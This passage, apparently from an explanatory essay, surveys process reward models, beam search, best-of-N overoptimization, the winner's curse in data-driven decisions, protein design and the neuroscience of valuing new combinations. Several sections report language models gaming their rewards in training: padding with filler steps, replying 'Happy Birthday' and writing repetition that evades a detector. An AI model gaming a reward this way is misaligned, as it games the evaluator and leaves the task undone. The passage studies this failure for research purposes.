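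Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used the cheaper method. They made eight attempts to finish the solution from each step and counted the step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. This test is lenient, because a mistaken step still passes 57% of the time if each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of recovering from it. A step that only restates the question will usually pass too, since the problem can still be solved from there.

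### Sum, product and minimum

To compare whole solutions, a program has to combine the step scores into one number. The table shows the step scores, each between 0 and 1, for a careful six-step solution and three alternatives.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | 5.40 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Padded: restates the question ten times, then guesses | ten of 0.9, then 0.2 | **9.20** | 0.07 | 0.20 |
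| One line: states an answer without working | 0.6 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.60 |
| Shaky: six doubtful steps | six of 0.82 | 4.92 | 0.30 | **0.82** |

Each rule selects a different rival over the careful solution. A sum rises with every step that has a positive score, so it favours padded solutions. A product can only fall as steps are added, so it favours short answers. The minimum depends only on the worst step, so the careful solution, with one step at 0.80, ranks below the shaky one, with six steps at 0.82.

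If each score were the exact probability that a step is right, given that the earlier steps are, the product would be the probability that the whole solution is right, and it would be right to rank the one-line answer first. But that answer shows no working in which the process reward model could find a mistake, so its score of 0.6 may well be too high. The product also depends on how many steps the solution is divided into. Six steps that each score 0.95 give a product of 0.74, while the same argument written as twelve steps that each score 0.95 gives 0.54.

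If the scores instead estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, they don't need combining, because the last score is already an estimate for the whole solution. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared the rules on 23 sets of mathematics problems. A language model with 7 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each problem, and for each rule the program picked the solution with the highest overall score. Using the last score gave the highest average accuracy, 72.7%. The average, minimum and product were within one percentage point of it, and the differences were not statistically significant. The sum gave 67.6%, less than the 71.4% from ignoring the scores and taking the most common answer.

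### Training on summed scores

The language model in that comparison had not learned to exploit the scores. Gao and colleagues showed what can happen when a model does. They trained a small language model with *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model's outputs more or less likely according to the reward they earn. The model received 5 points for a correct final answer, plus the score of each step, which was at most 1. Six filler steps scored at 0.9 each were worth 5.4 points, more than a correct answer.

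The model learned to write more and more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote remarks such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored above 0.9. It then added steps of a single word or emoji. These scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but the scores were still positive, and the solution's total reward reached 146.42.

Gao and colleagues proposed two rules that cap the total score. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero, so filler steps can no longer raise the total and weak steps lower it. With a threshold of 0.9, the careful solution in the table totals −0.1 and the padded one totals −0.7.

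*Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. For a solution with K steps scored r₁ to r_K, it ignores the last score and leaves the one before it unchanged, so the total is

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r_{K−2} − r_{K−1}) + r_{K−1} = r₁

When the step rewards are added up, every score except the first cancels, however many steps the solution has. The same happens when adding from any later step onward, so a step's credit is its own score plus the reward for a correct final answer. Filler written after a step doesn't change that step's credit.

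| Reward used in training | Accuracy on the MATH test |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.90% |
| Correct final answers only | 30.58% |
| Correct answers plus summed step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answers plus step scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answers plus step scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answers plus step scores with both | 31.44% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell further after that. Clip and Delta prevented the drop, but the step scores then raised accuracy by less than one point over rewarding correct answers alone. More familiar precautions, such as a fixed penalty per step or dividing by length, could still give some repetitive solutions a higher reward than correct ones.

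### Crediting the worst step

Another way to discourage padding, besides bounding the total, is to change how a solution's score is divided among its steps, as *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) does. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward. Suppose a solution has two planning steps scored +0.8 each, followed by a calculation with an error, scored −0.5. The credits are then 1.1, 0.3 and −0.5. Training makes the planning steps more likely and the calculation less likely, and a solution that stops after planning totals 1.6, more than the 1.1 for the full solution.

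Cheng and colleagues instead assign the worst step's score to every step up to that one, and zero to later steps. All three steps in the example then get −0.5, so the whole failed attempt becomes less likely. Training that rewards only correct final answers has a similar effect, because a wrong answer counts against every step that led to it.

With summed credit, the language models learned to think about problems without solving them. Training collapsed after 25 updates for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and by update 80 its average score on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With minimum-based credit, the average rose to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on checkable answers alone. On one of the benchmarks, methods that used step scores matched the accuracy of training on checkable answers in about 30% as many updates.

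Minimum-based credit delayed gaming but didn't end it. By update 270, step scores were still rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A process reward model of this type reads from left to right, so it scores a polite opening with no information about whether a solution will follow. Cheng and colleagues consider this failure inevitable with such models. In another training version, the reward was compared with an average that penalised solutions with more steps, and the model learned to write everything as one very long step.

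Adding checkable answers for about 10% of the training problems raised the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's average accuracy to 53.3%. Nearly all of the improvement over step scores alone came from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The improvement on the other four averaged less than one point. The other two language models gained 2 and 3 points on average across all five benchmarks.

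Training could fail even with these checkable answers. In a run with doubled step rewards, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer, so the answer checker marked them correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried treating repetitive solutions as wrong, but the model produced forms of repetition that their detector missed.

### Keeping the best-scoring partial solutions

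Step scores can also guide a search without training the language model. *Beam search* keeps a fixed number of partial solutions. The language model writes several possible next steps for each, the process reward model scores the results, and the program keeps the highest-scoring ones and permanently discards the rest.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse how such a search loses the right answer. Call a partial solution viable if it can still lead to the right answer, and doomed otherwise. Suppose the program keeps only the best-scoring candidate, and the scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. With v viable and d doomed candidates,

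chance of keeping a doomed candidate ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^v × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^d]

Φ is again the chance that a standard normal draw falls below a given value, and Γ is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any doomed one before random errors. The cutoff λ can be any number. The first factor is the chance that no viable candidate's error exceeds λ. The second factor is the chance that at least one doomed candidate's error exceeds Γ + λ, which is then enough to overtake every viable one.

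Suppose every step offers one viable candidate, worth 3σ more than each doomed one. A single doomed candidate would rarely outscore it, but the search compares it with the highest-scoring of them all. The table gives the exact chances of losing the viable candidate, which are higher than the lower bound. With 15 doomed candidates, for example, the bound is only 4.9% even with the best choice of λ.

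| Doomed candidates per step | Chance of losing the viable one at a step | Chance that it survives ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.4% | 64% |
| 15 | 13% | 24% |
| 63 | 27% | 4% |

The survival chances multiply because one wrong choice is final. With 15 doomed candidates, a 0.87 chance of surviving each choice falls to about 0.24 over ten choices. Joo and Klabjan assume that scores stay at least as accurate as the solution gets longer. Even if each later choice is safer than the one before, a longer solution adds more chances to make a fatal mistake.

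Keeping more candidates makes the search much less likely to discard a viable one. If the program keeps the best four of 16, four doomed candidates must score higher than the viable one to remove it. In the example, this cuts the chance of losing the viable candidate at each step from 13% to 1.6%, so it survives ten steps 85% of the time.

The table exaggerates the danger of comparing more candidates, because it adds only doomed ones. A language model that writes more continuations normally produces more viable ones too. With four viable and 12 doomed candidates, the chance of keeping a doomed one is 0.4%, a tenth of the chance with one viable and three doomed. As with best-of-N sampling, more candidates from the same source improve the choice when the errors are normally distributed and equally variable. Joo and Klabjan say that the benefit of extra candidates depends on whether the gain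 in viable ones outweighs the increase in doomed ones. Wider search can do harm if the extra candidates are worse than the first ones, or if doomed candidates have more variable errors or share the same errors.

### A penalty for similar candidates

Joo and Klabjan's remedy addresses shared errors. If a process reward model overrates one line of argument, it probably overrates small variations on it as well, and these can fill every place in the beam. Their program therefore chooses the set of candidates with the highest value of

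sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities over all ordered pairs, each candidate with itself included)

Similarity ranges from 0 to 1, and every candidate has a similarity of 1 with itself. B sets how large the shared errors could be. Suppose the program must keep two of three candidates. The first two score 0.90 and 0.89 and have a similarity of 0.95, while the third scores 0.80 and has a similarity of 0 with both. With B = 0.3, the first two are together worth 1.79 − 0.3 × √3.9 = 1.20. The first and third are worth 1.70 − 0.3 × √2 = 1.28, so the program keeps that pair.

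The square root has the same form as the standard deviation of a plan's total error when errors are correlated. Joo and Klabjan prove that the penalty equals the largest possible total error of the chosen set if similar candidates have similar errors and B limits the size of those errors. The program re-estimates B from how much the step scores vary within each solution.

Joo and Klabjan tested the method with two small language models on four sets of mathematics problems, with budgets of 16 and 64 parallel solutions. It had the best accuracy, or tied for the best, in 14 of the 16 settings, and added less than 1% to the running time. They report an average improvement of 17–35% over ordinary beam search with the same process reward model.

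That figure is a relative gain, and two of the problem sets contain only 30 problems each. On one of these, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, an 88% improvement. On the two larger sets, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.4. The average relative gains implied by the accuracies in the paper's main table are also smaller than the headline figure, between 3% and 28% depending on the language model and the budget.

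Joo and Klabjan found more direct evidence that the penalty protects against errors when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the step scores on 100 problems. Ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, compared with 1.4% for the version with the penalty.

### Guided search against repeated sampling

A simpler way to use the same computing power is to write many complete solutions independently and choose among them at the end. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared this with guided search, using two 7-billion-parameter language models. Guided search did better when the budget allowed only a few solutions, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it eventually fell behind. It did worse on hard problems and on problems unlike those in the training data.

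Yu and colleagues attribute the decline of guided search to scoring errors that misranked candidates and led the search to discard viable partial solutions. They counted a problem as solved if any of the finished solutions was correct. This measure favours repeated sampling, which discards nothing, but in practice a program has to pick one answer.

Cinquin and colleagues graded each method's final answer and found that the better search methods came close to repeated sampling. Their best result from repeated sampling was 72.7%, from choosing among eight solutions by the last score. Beam search reached 71.9%, and *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tests a partial solution by completing it and scoring the end, reached 71.2%. Neither was significantly worse, but both generated considerably more text. A search that always continued the highest-scoring partial solution and stopped at the first finished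 answer reached only 46.0%.

Early scores predicted the correctness of the final answer less well than late ones, with a correlation of about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Guided search has to rely on the early scores, which repeated sampling can ignore. A search that kept only the best next step did no better when it considered 20 candidates instead of six. For 79.8% of problems, at least one of eight sampled solutions was correct, so the process reward model also failed to identify some correct solutions when they were complete.

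These results all come from one language model paired with one process reward model. Joo and Klabjan's results are more mixed. Without the similarity penalty, guided search beat choosing among complete solutions in five of their 16 settings, tied in two and lost in nine. Four of the five wins came from one language model with the larger budget, where guided search was ahead on every problem set, so a larger budget doesn't always favor choosing among complete solutions.

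### Going back after a mistake

Neither beam search nor the similarity penalty can recover a discarded solution. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) introduces a search that can backtrack. It aims to produce varied good answers in the right proportions rather than find the highest-scoring one.

They first show how small errors build up without backtracking. Suppose a program writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and every string without a *c* is equally good. An evaluator values every partial string correctly, except that it overrates by 10% any that ends in *a*. At each position, the program then chooses *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. Over 10,000 letters it writes about 5,238 *a*'s, almost five standard deviations more than the 5,000 expected in a fair sample.

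Rohatgi and colleagues' method, *VGB*, moves at random through the tree of partial solutions. From any point it can add a step or erase the last one. The chance of adding a particular step is proportional to the language model's probability for that step multiplied by the estimated value of the result. The chance of erasing is proportional to the estimated value of the current partial solution. Overrating a partial solution makes VGB more likely to move to it but also more likely to turn back from it, and the two effects cancel. If VGB can score finished answers exactly, the finished answers it reaches appear in the right proportions in the long run, even though its scores for partial solutions are wrong.

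Backtracking also helps when warnings come late. In another example, the evaluator's score shows only whether the previous step was good. By then, a search that only moves forward can't undo a bad step, but VGB can erase it and try another.

The proof requires every score to be within a fixed factor of the true value. Under weaker assumptions, VGB is still guaranteed to rarely neglect good answers, but it needs many more moves. Even in the favourable case, the work to produce one finished answer grows with the cube of its length, although a modification reduces this to the square. The experiments were small, and the benefits mostly required extra computation. When a language model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB came closer to the right mix of lengths than a forward-only method, but the mix of data types showed no clear difference. None of the experiments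 tested long mathematical solutions of the kind on which guided search had failed.

### Better scores for the same search

Other researchers have tried to improve the scores. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to write out a check of each step before judging it. Their training used about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of the number used for a conventional process reward model built on the same language model. The new models were better than the conventional one at choosing among finished solutions and at guiding beam search. Although trained only on mathematics, they also outperformed it by 8% on science questions and 4.5% on programming problems.

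These experiments show that better step scores improve guided search, but not that guided search beats repeated sampling when both use the better scores. Written checks also take more computation than a single numerical score. The survey by Liu and colleagues concludes that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models for selection and search, if reliable step scores are available. It finds the advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, where gaming can be severe.

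Two groups have designed searches that respond to uncertain scores, with opposite results. One group, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, estimate how uncertain each score is and use a learned controller to decide where to use more computation. They prove that the losses of ordinary guided search grow in proportion to the amount of search, while a search that accounts for uncertainty can do better. They also report that their method reduces the harm from unreliable scores.

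*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* describes a different method with the same name. It uses a second learned model to predict where the process reward model is unreliable, and explores more continuations there. The predictions were good on problems like those in the training data. However, the search only matched beam search with ordinary instruction-following models, and it consistently worsened the performance of models trained for long reasoning. According to the paper, the underlying difficulty is that larger searches reach unfamiliar partial solutions that the process reward model wrongly scores as excellent.

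## Why search moves toward untested combinations

Some searches that don't involve reasoning also end up among unfamiliar candidates. A learned evaluator is trained on a limited range of cases, its *training distribution*, and usually makes larger errors outside it. Most combinations of parts lie outside that range, so the plan with the highest estimate probably does too.

Suppose a planner has ten slots with ten options each, and records of 10,000 past plans. There are 10^10 possible plans, so the records cover at most one in a million. Few of the others are close to a recorded plan. Only 3,735 plans differ from a given plan in just one or two slots, so at most about 37 million plans, or 0.4% of the total, are that close to a recorded one. About 35% of all plans differ from a given plan in every slot.

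Suppose the planner compares 100 familiar plans with some novel ones, and all of them are equally good. The familiar plans' estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, so the highest estimate among them is 2.5σ too high on average. The table shows how the number of novel plans and the size of the errors in their estimates affect the planner's choice.

| Novel plans | Standard deviation of their errors | Average of the highest novel estimate's error | Chance that a familiar plan wins |
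|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | σ | 2.5σ | 50% |
| 10,000 | σ | 3.9σ | 1% |
| 100 | 3σ | 7.5σ | about 2 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3σ | 11.6σ | practically zero |

In the last case, the planner would still choose a novel plan almost every time if every familiar plan were really worth 5σ more.

Some novel plans may be better than any familiar one, which is the usual reason to search. Suppose the true values of all the plans are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The highest-rated of the 100 familiar plans then has a true value 1.8σ above average. The highest-rated of the 10,000 novel plans has an estimate 12.2σ above average, but only a tenth of that is real, so its true value is just 1.2σ above average. Searching a hundred times as many plans gives a worse result because the evaluator's estimates of novel plans are so inaccurate.

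### Why high average accuracy is not enough

Testing the evaluator on fresh cases may not show how accurate it is on the plans a search finds, because fresh cases normally come from the training distribution and a search can leave it.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which unlimited data don't help. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises in proportion to the dose until 99% of the maximum dose, then drops steeply to zero at the full dose. An analyst has outcomes for doses spread evenly over the range and fits a straight line through zero. The line predicts that the full dose will give 99.5% of the best possible benefit, so the analyst chooses it and the patient gets no benefit.

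This is a good model by the usual measures. It explains 96% of the variation in outcomes, and a second line fitted to separate data would be identical. If the drop came closer to the full dose, the average error would shrink toward zero and the predicted benefit would approach the best possible, but the actual benefit would still be zero. Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop is unlikely with a single dose, but they argue that decisions with many variables leave much more room for small regions where a model is badly wrong.

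In their second example, the analyst could have fitted the correct model. Refugees can go to location A or B, and almost all past refugees went to B. A personal attribute affects their outcomes equally in both places, but with so few records from A, the data can hardly show whether it matters everywhere or only at B. The analyst uses regularisation, which keeps a model's coefficients small so that it doesn't fit noise. This splits the effect evenly between the two explanations, so the fitted model contains an interaction between person and place that doesn't exist. It predicts a gain from sending people with low values of the attribute to A, although moving them changes nothing. A second model trained on separate data would contain the same false interaction, so it would appear to confirm the gain.

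More data would eventually remove this error, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, but not the one in the dosage example, where no straight line fits.

To see how large the problem could be in practice, they simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations, using published figures on who arrives and where they go. In the simulation, a refugee's chance of employment was the average of a personal score and a location score, with no interaction between them. Every assignment that filled the same places therefore had the same expected employment rate. The standard method uses a model's predictions both to choose the assignment and to value it, and here it gave estimated gains of around 60%. Studies that used this method on real refugee data had reported gains of 22–75%.

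The simulation doesn't show that the real gains were zero. One of the research groups responded with new estimates that don't rely on predicted outcomes, and Bastani and colleagues say these rigorously establish gains. Such estimates use only the cases in which the proposed assignment matches the actual one, and they give more weight to less likely matches. They are right on average but very noisy when there are many possible assignments.

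The faulty method is common. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers published in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that used a fitted model to choose a policy and then reported the policy's benefit. All but two estimated that benefit with the same kind of model, and 35 used the very same model. The survey covers only one journal. It shows how many of the reported benefits could be inflated, but doesn't establish how many are.

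### Choosing the best of many answers

In best-of-N sampling, the true value of the selected answer can rise and then fall as a program compares more answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this overoptimization carefully. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they treated a large reward model's scores as true value. They then trained smaller reward models on the large model's preferences and used them to select answers.

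They measured the amount of search by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the language model's ordinary ones. For the best of n answers, that divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. The true value of the selected answer, compared with an ordinary one, followed the curve

true gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

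Past its peak, the gain declines slowly as n grows, because d grows only with the square root of log n. If the gain peaked at 1,000 answers, it would return to zero at about 50 billion, according to the formula. Larger reward models and more training data both gave higher peaks and smaller declines, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

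Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain such a decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton suspect that the selected answers were outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model might give high scores to answers that are far too long. They did not test this explanation separately.

Later theory shows how more search can do harm even if the evaluator's average error is small. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the shortfall from a good target policy by roughly

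C/N + √N · ε

Here values range from 0 to 1, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. ε is the evaluator's typical error on the language model's ordinary answers. C measures *coverage*, or how rarely the model writes the answers the target policy would give. If one answer in ten is good enough, C is 10.

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises because the winner may be the answer with the largest error. The winner's squared error can't exceed the sum of all N squared errors, which averages Nε², so its typical error is at most √N · ε.

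With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.67 for N = 16 answers, 0.19 for 159 and 0.50 for 2,500. These are worst-case limits, so real losses can be much smaller, but Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow with √N. The best N depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown and can differ from one question to the next.

In these experiments, only the weakest reward model lowered accuracy. The table shows how much accuracy changed, compared with generating a single answer, when each of four reward models chose from 8,192 answers by the small language model Phi-3-Mini.

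| Reward model | School mathematics | Mathematics and chemistry exams | Advanced mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| GEMMA-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| LLAMA-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

The exam figures are uncertain by about six points, so the loss in that column may be due to chance. The gains don't show that 8,192 was the best number of answers to compare.

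An evaluator can fail this way even if it is wrong about only a few answers. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) built evaluators that were exactly right except about their highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true value. If an evaluator is wrong about the 5% of answers it scores highest, the top-scoring answer out of 50 will be one of them 92% of the time.

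Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that true value either always moves in one direction as N grows or has a single turning point. This would make the best N easy to find, but the theorem as printed is too general because it covers any bounded true value. Suppose an answer is correct if its score is in the top 0.1% or between the 75th and 90th percentiles, and wrong otherwise. The chance of selecting a correct answer then rises from 15% with one sample to 36% with six, falls to 5% with 50, and rises again to 63% with 1,000. The conclusion holds if average true value rises with the score up to some point and then falls.

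The amount of training data limits how much a search can gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true gain each achieved with up to 8,192 answers. This peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that square root, 500 times as much data would raise the peak by only 40%.

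Aouad and colleagues derive this pattern from a model in which every answer's true value is independent of all the others. In that model, comparisons give no information about answers outside the data, so any gain must come from choosing among answers in the data. The pattern fitted the measurements closely, but a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model, so the close fit is only weak evidence that reward models learn so little about new answers.

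### Proteins with many mutations

Protein design provides a test with physical measurements. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each position in the chain is a slot with 20 options. A *mutation* replaces the amino acid at one position. Interactions between mutations, called *epistasis*, are common at the active site of an enzyme, according to *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning-Assisted Enzyme Engineering*. Epistasis can be helpful, because two mutations that are each harmful alone can be beneficial together. This is partly why *How far can you go?*, a review of protein prediction, says it is too pessimistic to expect only one in 1,024 combinations of ten mutations to be an improvement if half of all single mutations are harmful.

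Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, studied GB1, a small piece of a bacterial protein that binds to human antibodies. Even GB1 has more than 10^70 possible sequences. The researchers trained models on measurements of nearly all versions with one or two mutations, then searched for versions with 5 to 50 mutations that the models scored highly. For each combination of eight models and six mutation counts, they tested 41 designs in yeast cells, nearly 2,000 in all. The tests measured whether a design reached the cell surface, which usually requires it to fold properly, and whether it bound to antibodies.

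Researchers first tested how one type of network behaves far from its data by training 100 copies on the same measurements, changing only the random starting values. The copies agreed on proteins with up to two mutations, but their predictions diverged as the number of mutations grew, and became too extreme to be plausible. The data did not determine many of the networks' parameters, so their values depended largely on where training started.

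The laboratory results depended on both the model and the number of mutations.

| Model | Designs with 5 or 10 mutations | Designs with more mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, or a simple neural network | Nearly all bound better than the natural protein | Most soon stopped both binding and reaching the cell surface |
| Networks that look for patterns along the chain or in the protein's structure | Some bound, but few better than the natural protein | Many reached the surface, some even with 50 mutations, but did not bind |

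The additive model can't represent epistasis (interactions between mutations), yet it was among the best at designing proteins with five or ten mutations. The search had chosen individually beneficial mutations at only a few positions, and these evidently worked well together. The other models would have looked better on a standard accuracy test, because the additive model was clearly the worst on separate data with up to four mutations at positions known for strong epistasis. The pattern-based networks did well on that test but worse in the search.

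Fahlberg and colleagues suggest that the pattern-based networks learned general rules of folding but gave too little weight to the binding site. One design with 40 mutations reached the cell surface at more than twice the natural protein's level but did not bind. In follow-up tests of individual designs, the five with 5 or 10 mutations all bound better than the natural protein, and the five with 20 mutations all bound worse. Designs based on the combined predictions of all 100 networks were also much more reliable than designs from a single network.

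Even the successful designs may have improved something other than the intended property. Several gave stronger binding signals without a significantly higher affinity for the antibody. Fahlberg and colleagues think that these designs release the antibody more slowly and that the original experiments partly measured this release. If so, the search improved what the training data measured.

### When new combinations can be valued well

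An evaluator doesn't need to have seen a combination to value it accurately. If a plan's true value splits into a sum over small groups of parts, the data only have to cover the options within each group:

plan value = f₁(parts in group 1) + f₂(parts in group 2) + …

Suppose a plan has ten slots with ten options each, and only neighbouring slots interact. The nine pairs of neighbouring slots have 100 combinations each, so the planner has to learn the effects of 900 combinations instead of 10^10 plans. Each recorded plan gives information about nine of these combinations. In 1,000 random records, each combination appears ten times on average, and there is a 96% chance that all 900 appear at least once.

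If parts don't interact, the planner can value a new plan as accurately as a familiar one. The additive model for this problem has 91 free numbers. Suppose the planner has 9,100 records in which every two options from different slots appear together equally often, and each measured plan value has noise with standard deviation s. The model's estimate for any plan then has an error with standard deviation s × √(91/9,100) = 0.1s, whether or not the plan is in the records. Choosing the best-looking option in every slot makes the plan's estimated value too high by at most about 0.5s on average, and this error is no larger when the plan is new.

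The parts must have appeared in different combinations. If two options always occur together, we can't tell from the records which one is responsible for a good result. In the refugee example, nearly everyone had gone to B, so we could barely separate the attribute's general effect from an extra effect at B. The assumed groups must also be right, or the model will miss interactions.

*Functional Graphical Models* (2024) develops this idea for *offline design*, where a program searches for better designs using only past data. The paper uses a graph to link parts that have a joint effect, and bounds the loss from a search that follows the graph. The data must cover the combinations within each linked group, but need not cover complete designs. A follow-up, *Cliqueformer* (2024), trains a neural network to re-describe each design so that its value splits into a sum over small groups. The groups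 don't have to be known in advance, but the learned split can be wrong. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on chemical and genetic design tasks.

Biological data show that a small but varied sample can be enough to predict new cases well. Wagner (2024), in *Genotype sampling for deep-learning assisted experimental mapping*, used measurements of more than 260,000 versions of one protein. Several kinds of neural network explained over 90% of the variation, and training on about 1,000 examples gave 90% of that performance. Random samples, which contain mutations in many different combinations, gave the best predictions for new cases. Fahlberg and colleagues' models, by contrast, were trained on at most two mutations at a time. Wagner's figures are averages over all versions, however, and a search could still pick the few that a network gets badly wrong.

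Data on small changes can also be enough if complex interactions are weak. *Experimental exploration of a ribozyme neutral network* reports on an RNA enzyme that still functions in many mutated versions. A model trained mostly on versions with few mutations could predict distant ones, because interactions among small numbers of mutations accounted for most of the pattern.

Knowledge of the mechanism can play a similar role. *D-LIM* describes a neural network that predicts the effect of combined mutations through hidden traits, such as enzyme activity. Researchers can extend the network's predictions beyond the training range if they have measured the real trait for some mutants and the relation between the hidden and real traits is smooth.

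A good additive fit is not enough when a search combines many changes. In *Heterogeneity of the GFP fitness landscape and data-driven protein design*, a study of fluorescent proteins, sums of separate mutation effects explained 59–82% of the variation in brightness. One of these proteins has about 10^110 versions with 48 mutations, and the study estimates that perhaps only one in 10^11 of them works. At that rate, even a model that misclassifies only one in a million faulty proteins as working would accept about 100,000 faulty ones for every one that works.

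## How brains and brain-like AI designs value new plans

People often have to judge combinations they have never tried, such as an unfamiliar dish or a new job in a new city. Neuroscientists know something about how people imagine such combinations, but much less about whether people overvalue the ones they choose.

For a familiar option, the brain can use a stored value. It learns this from *reward prediction errors*, which are the differences between the reward received and the reward expected. After each experience,

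new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If a diner expects a café's lunch to be worth 5, finds it worth 8 and has a learning rate of 0.2, the stored value rises to 5.6. Over many lunches it becomes a running average that gives recent meals more weight.

A combination that someone has never tried has no stored value. They could add up the stored values of its parts, but then a person who likes onions and likes mints would expect to love onion-flavoured mints. They could instead imagine the whole combination and appraise that, which can reveal the clash. *Cortical and Hippocampal Correlates of Deliberation during Model-Based Decisions for Rewards* (Bornstein and Daw, 2013) describes a related process called *model-based* decision making, in which people use what they know about how things are connected, as when a chess player predicts an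 opponent's reply. An appraisal of an imagined combination can still be wrong if the person leaves out something important.

### Imagining tea jelly

In 2013, Helen Barron, Raymond Dolan and Timothy Behrens studied how people value foods they have never tasted. They combined familiar ingredients into 13 new foods, including tea jelly, onion mints and a raspberry and avocado smoothie. Nineteen people saw the foods but could not taste or smell them. The participants chose between pairs of foods in a brain scanner, and later bid for each food in an auction that measured how much they valued it.

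The researchers then tested whether people imagine tea jelly by combining their memories of tea and jelly. When the same brain cells respond twice in a row, the second response is usually weaker. If imagining tea jelly uses the cells that represent tea, the response to tea jelly should be weaker just after imagining tea than just after imagining an unrelated ingredient, such as avocado.

The response was weaker in two regions, the medial prefrontal cortex, which is active when people value things, and the hippocampus, which is important for memory. The effect faded as people imagined the same food repeatedly. It was also smaller in a second group of 19 people, who had tasted each food once beforehand. Barron, Dolan and Behrens concluded that people first imagine an unfamiliar food by combining separate memories, and soon form a representation of the whole. They suggest that repeated imagining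 can train the brain's valuation system in place of real experience. If so, the brain could store a mistaken value for a food before the person has tasted it.

Imagining a combination also seemed to link the memories of its ingredients, and the link was stronger in people who valued the new foods more highly. After the researchers adjusted for how much people liked the ingredients, the correlation between the strength of the link and the value of the new foods was 0.51 in the medial prefrontal cortex and 0.60 in the hippocampus. With 19 people, a measured correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The result suggests that the value of the whole matters separately from the values of the ingredients, but it doesn't show how the brain calculates the value of the whole.

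The experiment did not test for the optimizer's curse. The closest evidence is that, on average, people who had tasted the foods did not value them significantly differently from people who had not. But the curse can occur even when errors average zero. To detect it, researchers would have to let people pick their favourite untasted food, serve it to them and measure whether it was worse than they had expected.

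### Building a whole from blocks

The order or position of parts often matters in a plan, but "tea jelly" and "jelly tea" have the same ingredients. In *Generative replay underlies compositional inference in the hippocampal-prefrontal circuit*, Schwartenbeck, Baram and colleagues (2023) studied arrangements. They taught 30 people to build silhouettes from nine blocks, which can fit together in at least six trillion ways. Participants were right 89% of the time on the first day. They then worked out how to build new silhouettes while in a scanner.

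Write WX for a silhouette with block W on top of block X. If brain activity combines a pattern for "W on top" with a pattern for "X below", the patterns for whole silhouettes should obey a simple equation:

WX − YX + YZ = WZ

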